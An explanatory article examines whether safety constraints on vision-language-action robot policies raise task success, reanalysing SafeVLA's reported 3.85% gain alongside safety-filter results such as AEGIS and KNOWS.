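# Do safety constraints raise robot task success?

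## What the claim says and why it is surprising

A safety constraint on a robot limits what it may do while pursuing its goal, such as how often it may bump into furniture or whether it may touch a hot stove. Engineers usually expect such limits to lower performance, because a robot that has to keep clear of obstacles has fewer ways of getting a job done. But several recent papers report that robots trained or run under safety constraints complete more tasks than robots without them. In the best-known case, *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 3.85% rise in task success and an 83.58% fall in its measure of safety violations. Such a gain in task success could not occur if training always found the best available behaviour and tests scored exactly what training rewards. The proof takes two lines once a few terms are defined.

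### How these robots learn

The robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes such a model as a conditional probability, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$. This is the chance of action $a_t$ at time step $t$, given the robot's observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the robot acts, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated homes, the robot chooses from 20 actions at each step, such as driving 20 cm forward, turning by 30 degrees or picking something up.

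Developers train most VLAs by imitation. They collect demonstrations from experts and adjust $\theta$ so that the expert's action becomes more probable in each situation, which means minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big]$$

over the demonstrations. Nothing in this formula refers to whether the robot reached the goal. A network that copies well will usually succeed where the experts succeeded, but once a small error takes the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, there is nothing to copy.

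Reinforcement learning fine-tuning starts from the imitation-trained policy. The robot, usually a simulated one, attempts tasks, and a reward scores each attempt. The algorithm then makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected. Because the policy now learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, it can become much better at the task than the demonstrations it was trained on. In task-only fine-tuning, the reward depends only on the task. The usual measure of performance is the native success rate, the share of episodes (single attempts) in which the robot reaches the goal, regardless of what happens on the way.

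### Costs, budgets and the multiplier

A cost records safety violations separately from the reward. Zhang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each time step at which the robot breaks a given rule, however severe the violation, and 0 to every other step. Some violations take several steps to unfold, such as hitting a chair that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see, and for these they assign a cost of 1 at the last step only. The cumulative cost is the sum over an episode, so a robot that gets stuck in a corner and collides for twelve steps has a cumulative cost of 12.

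The cost budget is the highest average cumulative cost that training allows. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 20% of the cost at which task-only fine-tuning had settled. On their object-search task that cost was about 11.6, so the budget was roughly 2.3 violations per episode.

Reward, cost and budget together make a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b,$$

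$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget $b$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes rewards $r_t$ and costs $c_t$ count for less the later they come. Since $b$ limits the average cost across episodes, some episodes may exceed it as long as others fall far enough below it.

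The standard way to solve this problem introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on cost that changes during training:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi)-b\big].$$

Training alternates between two moves. One improves the policy on the combined score $r-\lambda c$, which methods for unconstrained problems can handle, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. The other adjusts the multiplier with a small step size $\alpha$:

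$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,[J_c(\pi)-b]\big).$$

The weight on cost rises while violations exceed the budget and falls otherwise.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this kind of training, illustrates the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine once, and if trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

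### The smaller-set argument

Write $\Pi$ for all the policies that the network can represent and $\Pi_C$ for those within the budget. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, define the goal of constrained training as the policy with the highest reward in $\Pi_C$. Call it $\pi^*$. It is also a member of $\Pi$, so the best policy in $\Pi$ has an expected reward at least as high:

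$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C}J_r(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J_r(\pi).$$

The two sides are equal when the best unconstrained policy already stays within the budget. At best, then, a constraint leaves the optimal task performance unchanged. Ray and colleagues expected a constraint to lower task performance in their environments, where they ran unconstrained algorithms partly to show that task and safety objectives "have meaningful trade-offs".

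The inequality is about expected reward, though, while papers report success rates. Expected reward equals the probability of success if the robot receives 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. With discounting, the two differ because later successes are worth less. Zhang and colleagues train with $\gamma=0.99$ and allow up to 600 steps per episode, so a success is worth 0.61 at step 50, 0.37 at step 100, and 0.05 at step 300.

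A policy that succeeds 80% of the time, always at step 50, has an expected discounted reward of about 0.48, while a slower one that succeeds 90% of the time at step 100 has about 0.33. Perfect unconstrained training would therefore choose the faster policy. If only the faster policy exceeds the budget, the constraint raises the success rate from 80% to 90% while lowering the reward. Reward and success can also diverge when rewards are shaped to encourage partial progress, such as moving closer to the target, because a policy can collect them without ever finishing the task. So the inequality applies to success rates only to the extent that reward tracks success.

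### Two routes, and then a third

Suppose that reward and success coincide, and that a robot has two ways of reaching an object. The short route succeeds 90% of the time and involves a collision in 30% of episodes. The safe route succeeds 85% of the time and involves a collision in 2%. Without a constraint, the best policy always takes the short route.

Add a budget: collisions in at most 5% of episodes. The short route on its own is far over, but the robot may still take it now and then. If it does so with probability $p$, the budget requires

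$$0.30\,p+0.02\,(1-p)\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le \frac{0.03}{0.28}\approx 0.107,$$

and the success rate is at most $0.85+0.05\times 0.107\approx 0.855$. The best policy within the budget succeeds about 85.5% of the time. That is a loss of 4.5 percentage points (the plain difference between two percentages) against the unconstrained 90%.

The textbook answer is for the robot to choose between routes by tossing a weighted coin, odd as that looks. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) restates and sharpens the classical bound that an optimal policy needs to mix at most one more deterministic policy than there are constraints, so at most two for a single budget. Sometimes the robot doesn't need the coin. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018)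 prove that when starting states and transitions both vary continuously, for any randomized policy there is a deterministic one that performs exactly as well. Roughly speaking, the robot can base its choice on chance variation in the scene instead of a coin toss.

The multiplier again has a definite value, $\lambda\approx 0.18$, at which the two routes score equally ($0.90-0.30\lambda=0.85-0.02\lambda$). Below that value the short route scores higher, so violations accumulate and $\lambda$ rises. Above it the safe route scores higher and $\lambda$ falls. A fixed penalty of 0.1 would keep the robot on the short route, and a fixed penalty of 0.5 would keep it on the safe route, with a success rate of 85%.

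All this assumes that training finds the optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* notes that the guarantee for the Lagrangian method holds only in the limit of infinite data, which no real training run reaches, with or without a constraint. Suppose the unconstrained learner never discovers the short route and settles on a third one, which succeeds 80% of the time and collides often. This is an ordinary outcome, because reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps from its starting point and can settle on a mediocre one. In the constrained run, the rising multiplier increases the penalty for collisions until the learner abandons the third route, finds the other two, and ends near 85.5%.

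The constraint now appears to have raised task success by 5.5 points. The inequality still holds, because the best unconstrained policy is the short route, at 90%, and the unconstrained run failed to find it. A longer run, a different random seed, or some other push away from the third route might have led to it. Ray and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that dividing a robot's instructions into "do"s and "don't"s lets learning search "a narrower and more useful set". But their conjecture is about how easily a robot learns and keeps to safety rules, not how many tasks it completes.

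A reported gain must therefore have a cause that the inequality does not cover. Learning may be imperfect, as on the third route. Training and test may differ in their scenes or, as in the discounting example, in what they score. The unconstrained policy may have had less training or a worse set-up. The metric may count a collision as a failed task, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Better than what?

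A report of higher task success may mean that the constrained policy beats the model it started from, task-only fine-tuning, or another safety method. Authors and readers often confuse these claims, and the smaller-set argument counts against only the claim to beat task-only fine-tuning.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims that adding a safety filter raises the starting model's average task success. The filter, AEGIS, corrects a policy's actions during execution without retraining the policy. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles, average success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, but success on the suite of long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The average gain contradicts no theorem, because a VLA with a filter is a different system and isn't limited to a subset of what the bare VLA could do. The underlying VLA had not been optimized for these cluttered scenes,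 and the filter adds information by using a second model to identify the most critical obstacle and an extra depth camera to help locate it.

The same comparison can also show no change in success. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a safety layer that reduced collisions on two legged robots. Success was unchanged on one robot, over 75 trials with the layer and 75 without, and higher on the other.

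If a policy fine-tuned with a safety constraint beats its starting model, that is very weak evidence that the constraint raised task success. In the object-search task of Zhang and colleagues, the starting model succeeded in 43.0% of episodes and the constrained policy in 86.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on the task alone reached 82.2%, so about 39 of the 43.5 points gained were possible without any constraint.

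Papers now commonly claim to beat another safety method. Tayal and Nambi's *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a success rate 0.13 higher than that of Zhang and colleagues' method, averaged over five environments, and *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports more success than AEGIS on SafeLIBERO. Such a result can mean only that the newer method reduces task success less than the older one did, with both still below what an unconstrained policy could reach. Some papers claim to beat both an unconstrained policy and another safety method. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 81.62% task success, higher than both the unguided VLA and an earlier kind of filter.

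The tables also need careful reading because some success rates measure safety as well as task completion. Tayal and Nambi call the unconstrained VLA the "upper bound on task performance", but in their results it scores below the method of Zhang and colleagues in all five environments, because the reported success rate counts only episodes without a violation. *SafeDojo* (2026) likewise reports its headline gain of 8.25 percentage points in safe success.

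The remaining claim is that safety-constrained training beats task-only fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues make it with their 3.85% figure. They compare against FLaRe, which fine-tunes a VLA by reinforcement learning on task performance alone. They started FLaRe from the same imitation-trained model and gave it at least as many training steps. The constrained run finished with the higher success rate, even though it had to keep within a safety budget while FLaRe could use any policy the network can represent.

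## The SafeVLA result and what its 3.85% means

The 3.85% that Zhang and colleagues report is a relative change. Average success across their three simulated household tasks rose from about 78% to 81%, or 3 percentage points. They first presented this as an improvement in task performance, but their later interpretation, that safety training left performance intact, fits their data better.

### Simulated homes with built-in hazards

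The robot runs on SPOC, a VLA that learned by imitation from millions of frames of expert trajectories in simulated homes. It receives images from two cameras, one pointing in the direction of travel and one at the arm, and bases each action on a window of up to 100 time steps. Zhang and colleagues chose SPOC partly because it had already achieved a 56% success rate on real robots.

Zhang and colleagues trained the robot and ran their main tests in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors, using computer-generated houses from the ProcTHOR collection. For every ten training houses, they reserved one for testing, so the robot had never seen the test houses.

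SafeVLA's benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks. In Safety-ObjNav (200 test scenes), the robot has to drive to a spot near a named object. In Safety-PickUp (171 scenes), it has to pick up an object already in view. Safety-Fetch (172 scenes) combines the two.

Five kinds of violation add to the cost:

- Corners: the robot gets stuck in a tight space and keeps colliding with the furniture or walls around it.
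- Blind spots: the robot hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- Fragile collections: while reaching for one object, the robot knocks over or shifts others that stand close by.
- Critical points: the robot disturbs an object that was barely stable, such as a knife balanced on the edge of a table. To find these objects, the simulator gives everything in the scene a tiny push and records what moves.
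- Dangerous equipment: the robot touches anything on a list of hazardous items, which includes gas canisters and handsaws.

Each rule is a yes-or-no test that the simulator can run automatically. The dangerous-equipment rule is broken when, at the same time step, a hazardous item is within the robot's reach, the robot interacts with it, and the interaction is unsafe. The cumulative cost adds up all five kinds of violation, so a step that breaks two rules adds 2.

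The hazards in the training scenes affected task success as well as safety. Zhang and colleagues ran the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without hazards. That policy succeeded in 64.5% of Safety-ObjNav episodes, compared with 86.5% for the policy trained in the hazardous homes, and its safety cost was nearly three times as high. Its success rate was also far below the 82.2% that task-only fine-tuning reached, so a safety constraint doesn't raise success by itself. The choice of training scenes made a difference of 22 percentage points, about five times the 4.3-point gain over task-only fine-tuning on this task.

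### Three ways to fine-tune the same model

Zhang and colleagues compare SafeVLA, their constrained policy, with two others that start from the same SPOC model. FLaRe is the task-only baseline, and FLaRe-RS (RS for reward shaping) adds a fixed penalty for violations to FLaRe's reward.

SafeVLA trained for 15 million steps on Safety-ObjNav and Safety-PickUp and for 25 million on Safety-Fetch, the hardest of the three. FLaRe and FLaRe-RS trained for at least as long, though that doesn't guarantee that each method was set up equally well. Zhang and colleagues call the comparisons with FLaRe and FLaRe-RS "fair" and their other comparisons "unfair". The unfair ones include models trained only by imitation, a navigation model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, and two models that also receive the target's position in the image.

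The 20% budget is set relative to FLaRe's cost, not to an outside standard of how many collisions a household could tolerate. A policy that used its whole budget on every task would have a cost about 80% below FLaRe's, so the headline fall of 83.58% mostly shows that training met its designers' target. Success had no such target and could have moved in either direction.

### Collisions do not count as failures

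An episode succeeds if the robot reaches its goal within 600 steps. If it doesn't, the simulator ends the episode and records a failure. A collision adds to the cost but doesn't end the episode, so the robot can still succeed.

Zhang and colleagues show an example on their project page. A baseline robot told to find and hold a bowl pushes a cooler across the floor, gets caught beside a bathtub, scatters billiard balls and then repeatedly drives its arm into a drawer. It finally picks up the bowl, and the researchers describe the task as completed.

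Some cumulative costs are also too high for episodes to have ended at the first collision. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. FLaRe's cumulative cost averaged 71.68 per episode, against 14.63 for SPOC and 2.20 for SafeVLA. A robot can collect dozens of violations in one episode only if the episode continues after each one.

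The main results therefore report native success rates, so SafeVLA's advantage did not come from a metric that scores collisions as failures. Collisions may still physically cause failures, for example by trapping the robot until its steps run out, and FLaRe's failed episodes tended to have higher costs than its successful ones.

### The main results

SafeVLA had the highest success rate of the three policies on every task:

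| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe (task-only) | FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 86.5% | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| Safety-PickUp | 92.8% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Safety-Fetch | 63.7% | 60.5% | 45.0% |
| Mean of the three (own calculation) | 81.0% | 78.0% | 70.6% |

SafeVLA beat FLaRe by 4.3 percentage points on Safety-ObjNav, 1.6 on Safety-PickUp and 3.2 on Safety-Fetch. On the 200 scenes of Safety-ObjNav, 4.3 points is only eight or nine extra successes, which could well be due to chance. FLaRe-RS did much worse than FLaRe on two of the tasks, so adding a safety penalty to training can also reduce success considerably.

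The differences in cost are much larger. SafeVLA's average cumulative cost was 1.854 on Safety-ObjNav, 0.372 on Safety-PickUp and 8.084 on Safety-Fetch, for a total of 10.310. FLaRe's total was 62.796, with 12.356 from Safety-ObjNav and 50.44 from the two tasks that require the arm. FLaRe-RS had a cost of 4.75 on Safety-ObjNav, so the fixed penalty had already removed more than half of FLaRe's violations there. SafeVLA's cost on that task was 61% lower than FLaRe-RS's.

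Safety-Fetch remained far from safe after constrained training, averaging about eight violations per episode. That average is surprising because Zhang and colleagues also report that no SafeVLA test episode had a cumulative cost above 10. Both can be true only if most Safety-Fetch episodes came close to that limit, or if the report of no episodes above 10 covers only some of the tasks.

### Reconstructing the two percentages

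Both headline figures follow from these results with simple arithmetic, although this is a reconstruction and the authors may have worked differently. The safety figure matches the fall in summed cost:

$$1-\frac{10.310}{62.796}=0.8358.$$

This calculation adds up the costs before comparing them, so the tasks with the most violations dominate the result. Safety-Fetch alone accounts for 78% of SafeVLA's remaining cost.

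Zhang and colleagues give SafeVLA's cost on Safety-Fetch as 8.084 in their main table but as 8.984 in a later table on altered scenes. Only 8.084 gives the headline reduction of 83.58%, but the average changes in the later table match only 8.984. One value is presumably a typing error. Using the higher one would change the reduction slightly, to 82.15%.

The success figure takes one more step. The mean success rates are

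$$\frac{0.865+0.928+0.637}{3}=0.810,\qquad \frac{0.822+0.912+0.605}{3}\approx 0.780,$$

and their ratio is

$$\frac{0.81}{0.78}\approx 1.0385.$$

That is a relative increase of 3.85%, which matches the published figure only if the means are first rounded to two decimals. Without rounding, FLaRe's mean is 0.7797 and the increase is 3.89%. Averaging the relative increases on the three tasks gives 4.09%. The published figure therefore most likely comes from the ratio of the rounded means.

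The difference between the means is 3.0 percentage points. Readers can easily mistake "+3.85%" for that difference, especially since the underlying results are also percentages. Weighting each task by its number of test scenes gives SafeVLA a lead of 3.1 points, or about 17 successes in 543 scenes.

### Does the gain appear elsewhere?

If the constraint itself raised success, similar gains should appear when the same method is applied to other models. Zhang and colleagues tried it on four other navigation models, which combine two designs, EmbCLIP and Embodied-Codebook, with different image encoders. They compared each model before and after constrained training. On two established navigation benchmarks, ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR, success changed as follows, in percentage points:

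| Model | ProcTHOR | RoboTHOR |
|---|---|---|
| EmbCLIP | −2.1 | +2.5 |
| Embodied-Codebook | +5.7 | −0.6 |
| EmbCLIP with DINOv2 | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| Embodied-Codebook with DINOv2 | −2.0 | −0.8 |

Success rose in four cases and fell in four, with an average gain of 1.3 points. Safety violations fell in all eight, by between 3.5 and 13.2 per episode. The average gain in success is hard to attribute to the constraint, because the constrained models had received more training than the original models they were compared with. Zhang and colleagues describe success in these experiments as "stable".

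SafeVLA's success rate on Safety-ObjNav fell by an average of 4.2 points, to 82.3%, in homes with altered colours, lighting and surface materials. That is almost exactly FLaRe's success rate in unaltered homes, so the visual changes affected success about as much as the choice between constrained and task-only training.

Experiments on physical robots add little evidence so far. In the March 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they could not yet test SafeVLA on a real robot because they lacked facilities and equipment. The NeurIPS 2025 version includes a physical trial but gives no success counts, so it cannot show whether the constrained policy completes more tasks than FLaRe outside the simulator. Zhang and colleagues still name reliance on simulation as a primary limitation and call extensive testing on physical robots "a necessary next step".

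### From "outperforms" to "maintaining"

Zhang and colleagues posted the SafeVLA preprint on 5 March 2025 and revised it on 31 May, describing the work in the revised abstract as an "integrated safety approach". In the March version's conclusion, they wrote that SafeVLA "outperforms the state-of-the-art method in both safety and task performance", with average improvements of 83.58% and 3.85% respectively. In the NeurIPS abstract, they claim the same 83.58% reduction in cost "while also maintaining task success rate (+3.85%)".

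The two sentences appear to be based on the same results, since both percentages are identical, as are SafeVLA's success rate and total cost on Safety-ObjNav. But the claim changed. Saying that a policy outperforms another requires evidence that the difference is real, while a small positive difference more easily supports saying that it maintains success, which means only that it isn't noticeably worse.

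The weaker claim also matches SafeVLA's research question, which was how to build safety constraints into VLAs "without loss of performance". It fits the other results too, since success on Safety-ObjNav dropped to FLaRe's level of 82.2% when Zhang and colleagues halved the budget. But they still sometimes describe the result as an improvement. The results section of the NeurIPS version refers to "maintained task performance" and, in the next sentence, to an average increase of 3.85%. The project page labels the figure a "Success Rate increase", so someone who reads only that page could reasonably conclude that the constraint made the robot better at its tasks.

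Later writers have mostly treated SafeVLA as a safety method. An unsigned online summary of Zhang and colleagues' paper repeats the cautious wording, "maintaining task performance (+3.85%)". *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the gap between success and safety, describes SafeVLA as one of the first safety-alignment methods for VLAs. It also objects that SafeVLA's cost measure exists only for Safety-CHORES, which is too strong, because Zhang and colleagues also applied the measure to ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR. Those were their own experiments, however, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

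In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues explain that papers like SafeVLA's report success rates to counterbalance the safety metrics, since a robot that refused every task would have a perfect safety record but be useless. For that purpose, it is enough that SafeVLA's success rate did not fall.

Tayal and Nambi come closest to describing a gain. They write that SafeVLA offers "a clear improvement over entirely unconstrained models" and that its remaining collisions limit its task success. But their success rate does not count episodes with a violation as successes, so a policy can raise it by colliding less, even if it reaches the goal no more often. Their results therefore cannot confirm the 3.85%.

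## Collisions that cause task failure

SafeVLA's success rate does not penalize collisions, so avoiding them can raise it only if collisions physically stop the robot from finishing. A robot that drives into a tight corner may push against the walls until its 600 steps run out. An arm can knock the target out of reach or topple something else in front of it. A bump on the way can jar an object out of the gripper. Even a harmless collision takes time, because a robot that uses 50 steps to free itself from a doorway has 50 fewer for searching the rest of the house.

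Getting stuck seems to have been FLaRe's main problem. Zhang and colleagues found that collisions in tight corners made up 7.79 of FLaRe's 12.01 violations per episode. SafeVLA averaged 0.54 of these collisions, which account for 71% of the difference in total violations between the two models. The researchers also counted some behaviours that the training rules didn't name. FLaRe averaged 5.4 violations per episode for spinning or rocking without getting anywhere, and SafeVLA averaged 0.2. SafeVLA evidently wasted fewer steps, but these counts don't show how many of FLaRe's failures came from collisions.

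### What fewer collisions are worth

Let $c$ be the share of episodes with at least one collision, $p$ the success rate in episodes without a collision, and $q$ the success rate in episodes with one. The overall success rate is

$$S=(1-c)\,p+c\,q.$$

Suppose a robot collides in 40% of episodes, succeeds in 90% of the others, and still succeeds in half of those with a collision. Then

$$S=0.60\times 0.90+0.40\times 0.50=0.74.$$

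A safety constraint now cuts the collision rate to 10%. The robot has to take detours, so its success rate in collision-free episodes slips to 87%:

$$S=0.90\times 0.87+0.10\times 0.50=0.833.$$

Success rises by 9.3 percentage points even though the detours do some harm. But if collisions are mostly harmless, with $q=0.85$, the same change lowers success from 0.880 to 0.868.

Writing 0 for the robot before the constraint and 1 for the robot after it, and assuming that $q$ stays the same, the change in success is

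$$S_1-S_0=(c_0-c_1)(p_1-q)-(1-c_0)(p_0-p_1).$$

The first term is the benefit from the collisions that the constraint prevents. The second is the loss from detours in episodes that would have had no collision without the constraint. In the example, the benefit is 11.1 points when $q=0.50$ and 0.6 points when $q=0.85$, while the loss is 1.8 points in both cases. The benefit and loss are equal at $q=0.81$, where the constraint has no net effect on task success.

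The mechanism could be large enough to explain SafeVLA's result. FLaRe failed in 17.8% of Safety-ObjNav episodes, and collisions would have to have caused about a quarter of those failures to account for SafeVLA's 4.3-point lead. On Safety-PickUp, violations fell by 95% but success rose by only 1.6 points, which suggests that most collisions in that task did little to reduce success. Zhang and colleagues' tables give average costs but not $c$, $p$ or $q$, so the formula can't show whether the mechanism explains SafeVLA's result.

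### Which comes first, the collision or the failure?

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between cumulative cost and success across FLaRe's test episodes, so episodes with more violations succeeded less often. For SafeVLA the correlation was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.0136, which is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance if there were none. Because this is above their threshold of 0.01, they treat SafeVLA's cost and success as uncorrelated and conclude that its safety is "largely decoupled from task success".

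This conclusion is too strong. At the usual 5% threshold, SafeVLA's correlation would also be significant. The reported p-values imply about 190 episodes per policy. At that sample size, the difference between −0.39 and −0.18 has a p-value of about 0.02 (own calculation, treating the two samples as independent), so it is also not significant at the 1% level. SafeVLA's costs also vary much less than FLaRe's, which would weaken the correlation even if each collision reduced task success as much as before.

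A more serious problem is that failure can raise cost, because a successful episode tends to end early while a failing one can run for all 600 steps. Suppose a robot bumps into something once every 50 steps, with no effect on its task. Its cost would be 2 if it succeeded at step 100 and 12 if it never found the target. Cost and failure would be strongly correlated even though no collision had caused a failure.

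The test with impossible tasks shows that this is a real possibility. Collisions cannot have caused the failures in that test, yet FLaRe's average cost was 71.68, nearly six times its average in ordinary object search.

Misinterpreting instructions may also cause both collisions and task failure. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, FLaRe's success rate fell from 82.2% to 57.0% and its average safety cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5. Even if every violation in the original test had occurred in a failed episode, the additional failures alone would have raised the average cost only to about 30. FLaRe must therefore have collided more per episode when it could not identify its target from the instructions.

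For two other policies, cost fell as failures rose. SPOC's success fell from 43% to 34% with the synonyms, and its cost fell slightly. When the researchers changed the order of SafeVLA's instructions, its success fell from 86.5% to 19.5% and its cost fell from 1.9 to 1.3. Zhang and colleagues observed that SafeVLA, when given an impossible instruction, tends to explore cautiously for a while and then largely stop moving. How much cost a failure adds therefore depends on what the robot does when it cannot work out how to follow its instructions.

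A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test is to prevent the collisions without changing the policy and see whether the robot succeeds more often.

### AEGIS as an experiment

Comparing a robot with and without a runtime safety filter comes close to that test. The filter leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so extra training cannot explain a difference in the results.

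AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, first uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to get in the robot's way, based on the instruction and a camera image. An object detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras are used to convert it into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS discards outliers and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid represents the robot's gripper.

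The filter then keeps the two ellipsoids apart. Let $h$ measure the gap between them, $u_{\text{vla}}$ the motion that the VLA proposes and $u$ the motion that the robot carries out. At each step AEGIS solves

$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{vla}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge -10\,h.$$

The filter picks the motion closest to the VLA's own that doesn't close the gap $h$ too quickly. The smaller the gap, the more slowly it may shrink, and at $h=0$ it may not shrink at all. If the VLA's motion already meets this condition, the filter doesn't change it. Engineers call such a function $h$ a control barrier function.

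SafeLIBERO, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built for AEGIS, has 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each. An obstacle is close to the target object at Level I and in the robot's path at Level II. The robot succeeds if it completes the task within 300 steps, or 550 in the suite of long tasks. A collision doesn't end the episode or count as a failure. In one setting, the unfiltered VLA, Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$, avoided collisions in only 18.7% of episodes but succeeded in 50.9%, so many of its successes must have included a collision. Based on these two figures, $q$, the success rate in episodes with a collision, is between 0.40 and 0.63.

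Hu and colleagues report improvements of 59.16% in obstacle avoidance and 17.25% in task success, both measured in percentage points. These figures come from a setting in which the robot can move its gripper but not rotate it. There, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 18.7% to 77.9% and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%, a relative increase of 34%.

With rotation allowed, the gain in success was only 9.7 points. AEGIS did about equally well in both settings, but the unfiltered VLA reached 57.8% once it could rotate its gripper, so much of the larger headline gain came from a weaker baseline. The smaller gain is still evidence that collisions were causing failures, because the two robots shared the same weights. Hu and colleagues report that the unfiltered robot got stuck on obstacles or knocked them over so that they hid the target, especially in the Object suite at Level I. They don't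 count how often each happened.

They also take execution time as proof that AEGIS avoids unnecessary movements, because the average fell from 260.8 to 257.6 steps with rotation. But the average appears to include failed episodes at the full time limit. On the long tasks, one weaker VLA succeeded in 3.5% of episodes and averaged 541.5 of the 550 steps. If so, more successes would lower the average even if successful episodes got no shorter. If every failed episode ran to the limit, successful episodes took 4% to 12% longer with AEGIS in all four suites. Detours could explain the increase, although some of the extra steps may come from harder scenes that only the robot with AEGIS could complete.

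### Where filters help and where they don't

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, provide the figures needed to calculate $p$ and $q$. Their filter, KNOWS, also uses a control barrier function. It uses the VLA's internal attention to identify the object the robot is heading for, treats every other object as an obstacle, and updates the obstacles' positions at every step. They tested it with $\pi_{0.5}$ on SafeLIBERO, to which they added a Level III, where an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops.

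Besides success and collision rates, they report the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision. Dividing that share by $1-c$ gives $p$, and dividing the remaining successes by $c$ gives $q$. Four of their twelve combinations of suite and level show how much the outcome can vary:

| Scenes | $c$, no filter | $p$, no filter | $q$, no filter | $p$, KNOWS | Success, no filter | Success, KNOWS |
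|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Level I | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 51.0% | 87.0% |
| Object, Level I | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 43.0% | 71.0% |
| Spatial, Level III | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Long, Level II | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 47.0% | 35.0% |

In the Object scenes, collisions caused many task failures, and the filter prevented most of the collisions. With the new collision rate of 6.5%, the new $p$ and the old $q$, the formula predicts a success rate of 73%, and the actual rate was 71%.

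In the Spatial scenes with a moving obstacle, the unfiltered robot collided slightly more often but usually succeeded anyway, so avoiding collisions could help little, and the filter's corrections lowered $p$. The formula predicts a fall to 79%, but success fell to 66.5% because $q$ also dropped, from 0.85 to 0.41. The collisions that get past a filter may be the worst ones, or they may follow a detour that has already made success less likely. Treating $q$ as constant is therefore only a rough approximation.

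Collisions were harmful in the long tasks, but $p$ fell by more than half under KNOWS, which cancelled the benefit of avoiding them.

Across all twelve combinations, average success rose from about 61% to 69%. Success rose in seven combinations and fell in five, including all three levels of the long tasks. Park and colleagues write that on static scenes KNOWS keeps success comparable to a simpler filter's, which is a weaker claim than matching the robot without a filter. The estimates of $p$ without a filter are uncertain because the unfiltered robot seldom avoided a collision. In the Goal scenes of the table, only 10 of 200 episodes were collision-free, and those may have been the easiest.

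### Corrections the policy has never seen

The fall in $p$ may happen because a filter that pushes the arm up and around an obstacle can leave it in a position that no demonstration covers, where an imitation-trained policy has no example to copy. Hu and colleagues saw this with AEGIS and call it safety-induced distribution shift. The robot avoided the obstacle, rose to a height rarely seen in training, and then sometimes failed to get back to the task.

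Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a physical robot arm. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, on 200 demonstrations of ordinary task completion. In the tests an obstacle blocked the direct path in every episode, and each policy ran 20 times with and 20 times without an AEGIS-style filter:

| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
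|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30% | 5% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T | 35% | 40% |
| Close drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 45% | 5% |
| Close drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% |

The unfiltered robot collided in every episode and the filtered one in none. This simplifies the formula, making the middle column equal to $q$ and the last column equal to $p$. Over all 80 pairs of runs, the robots succeeded 36 times when they hit the obstacle and 18 times when the filter made them avoid it.

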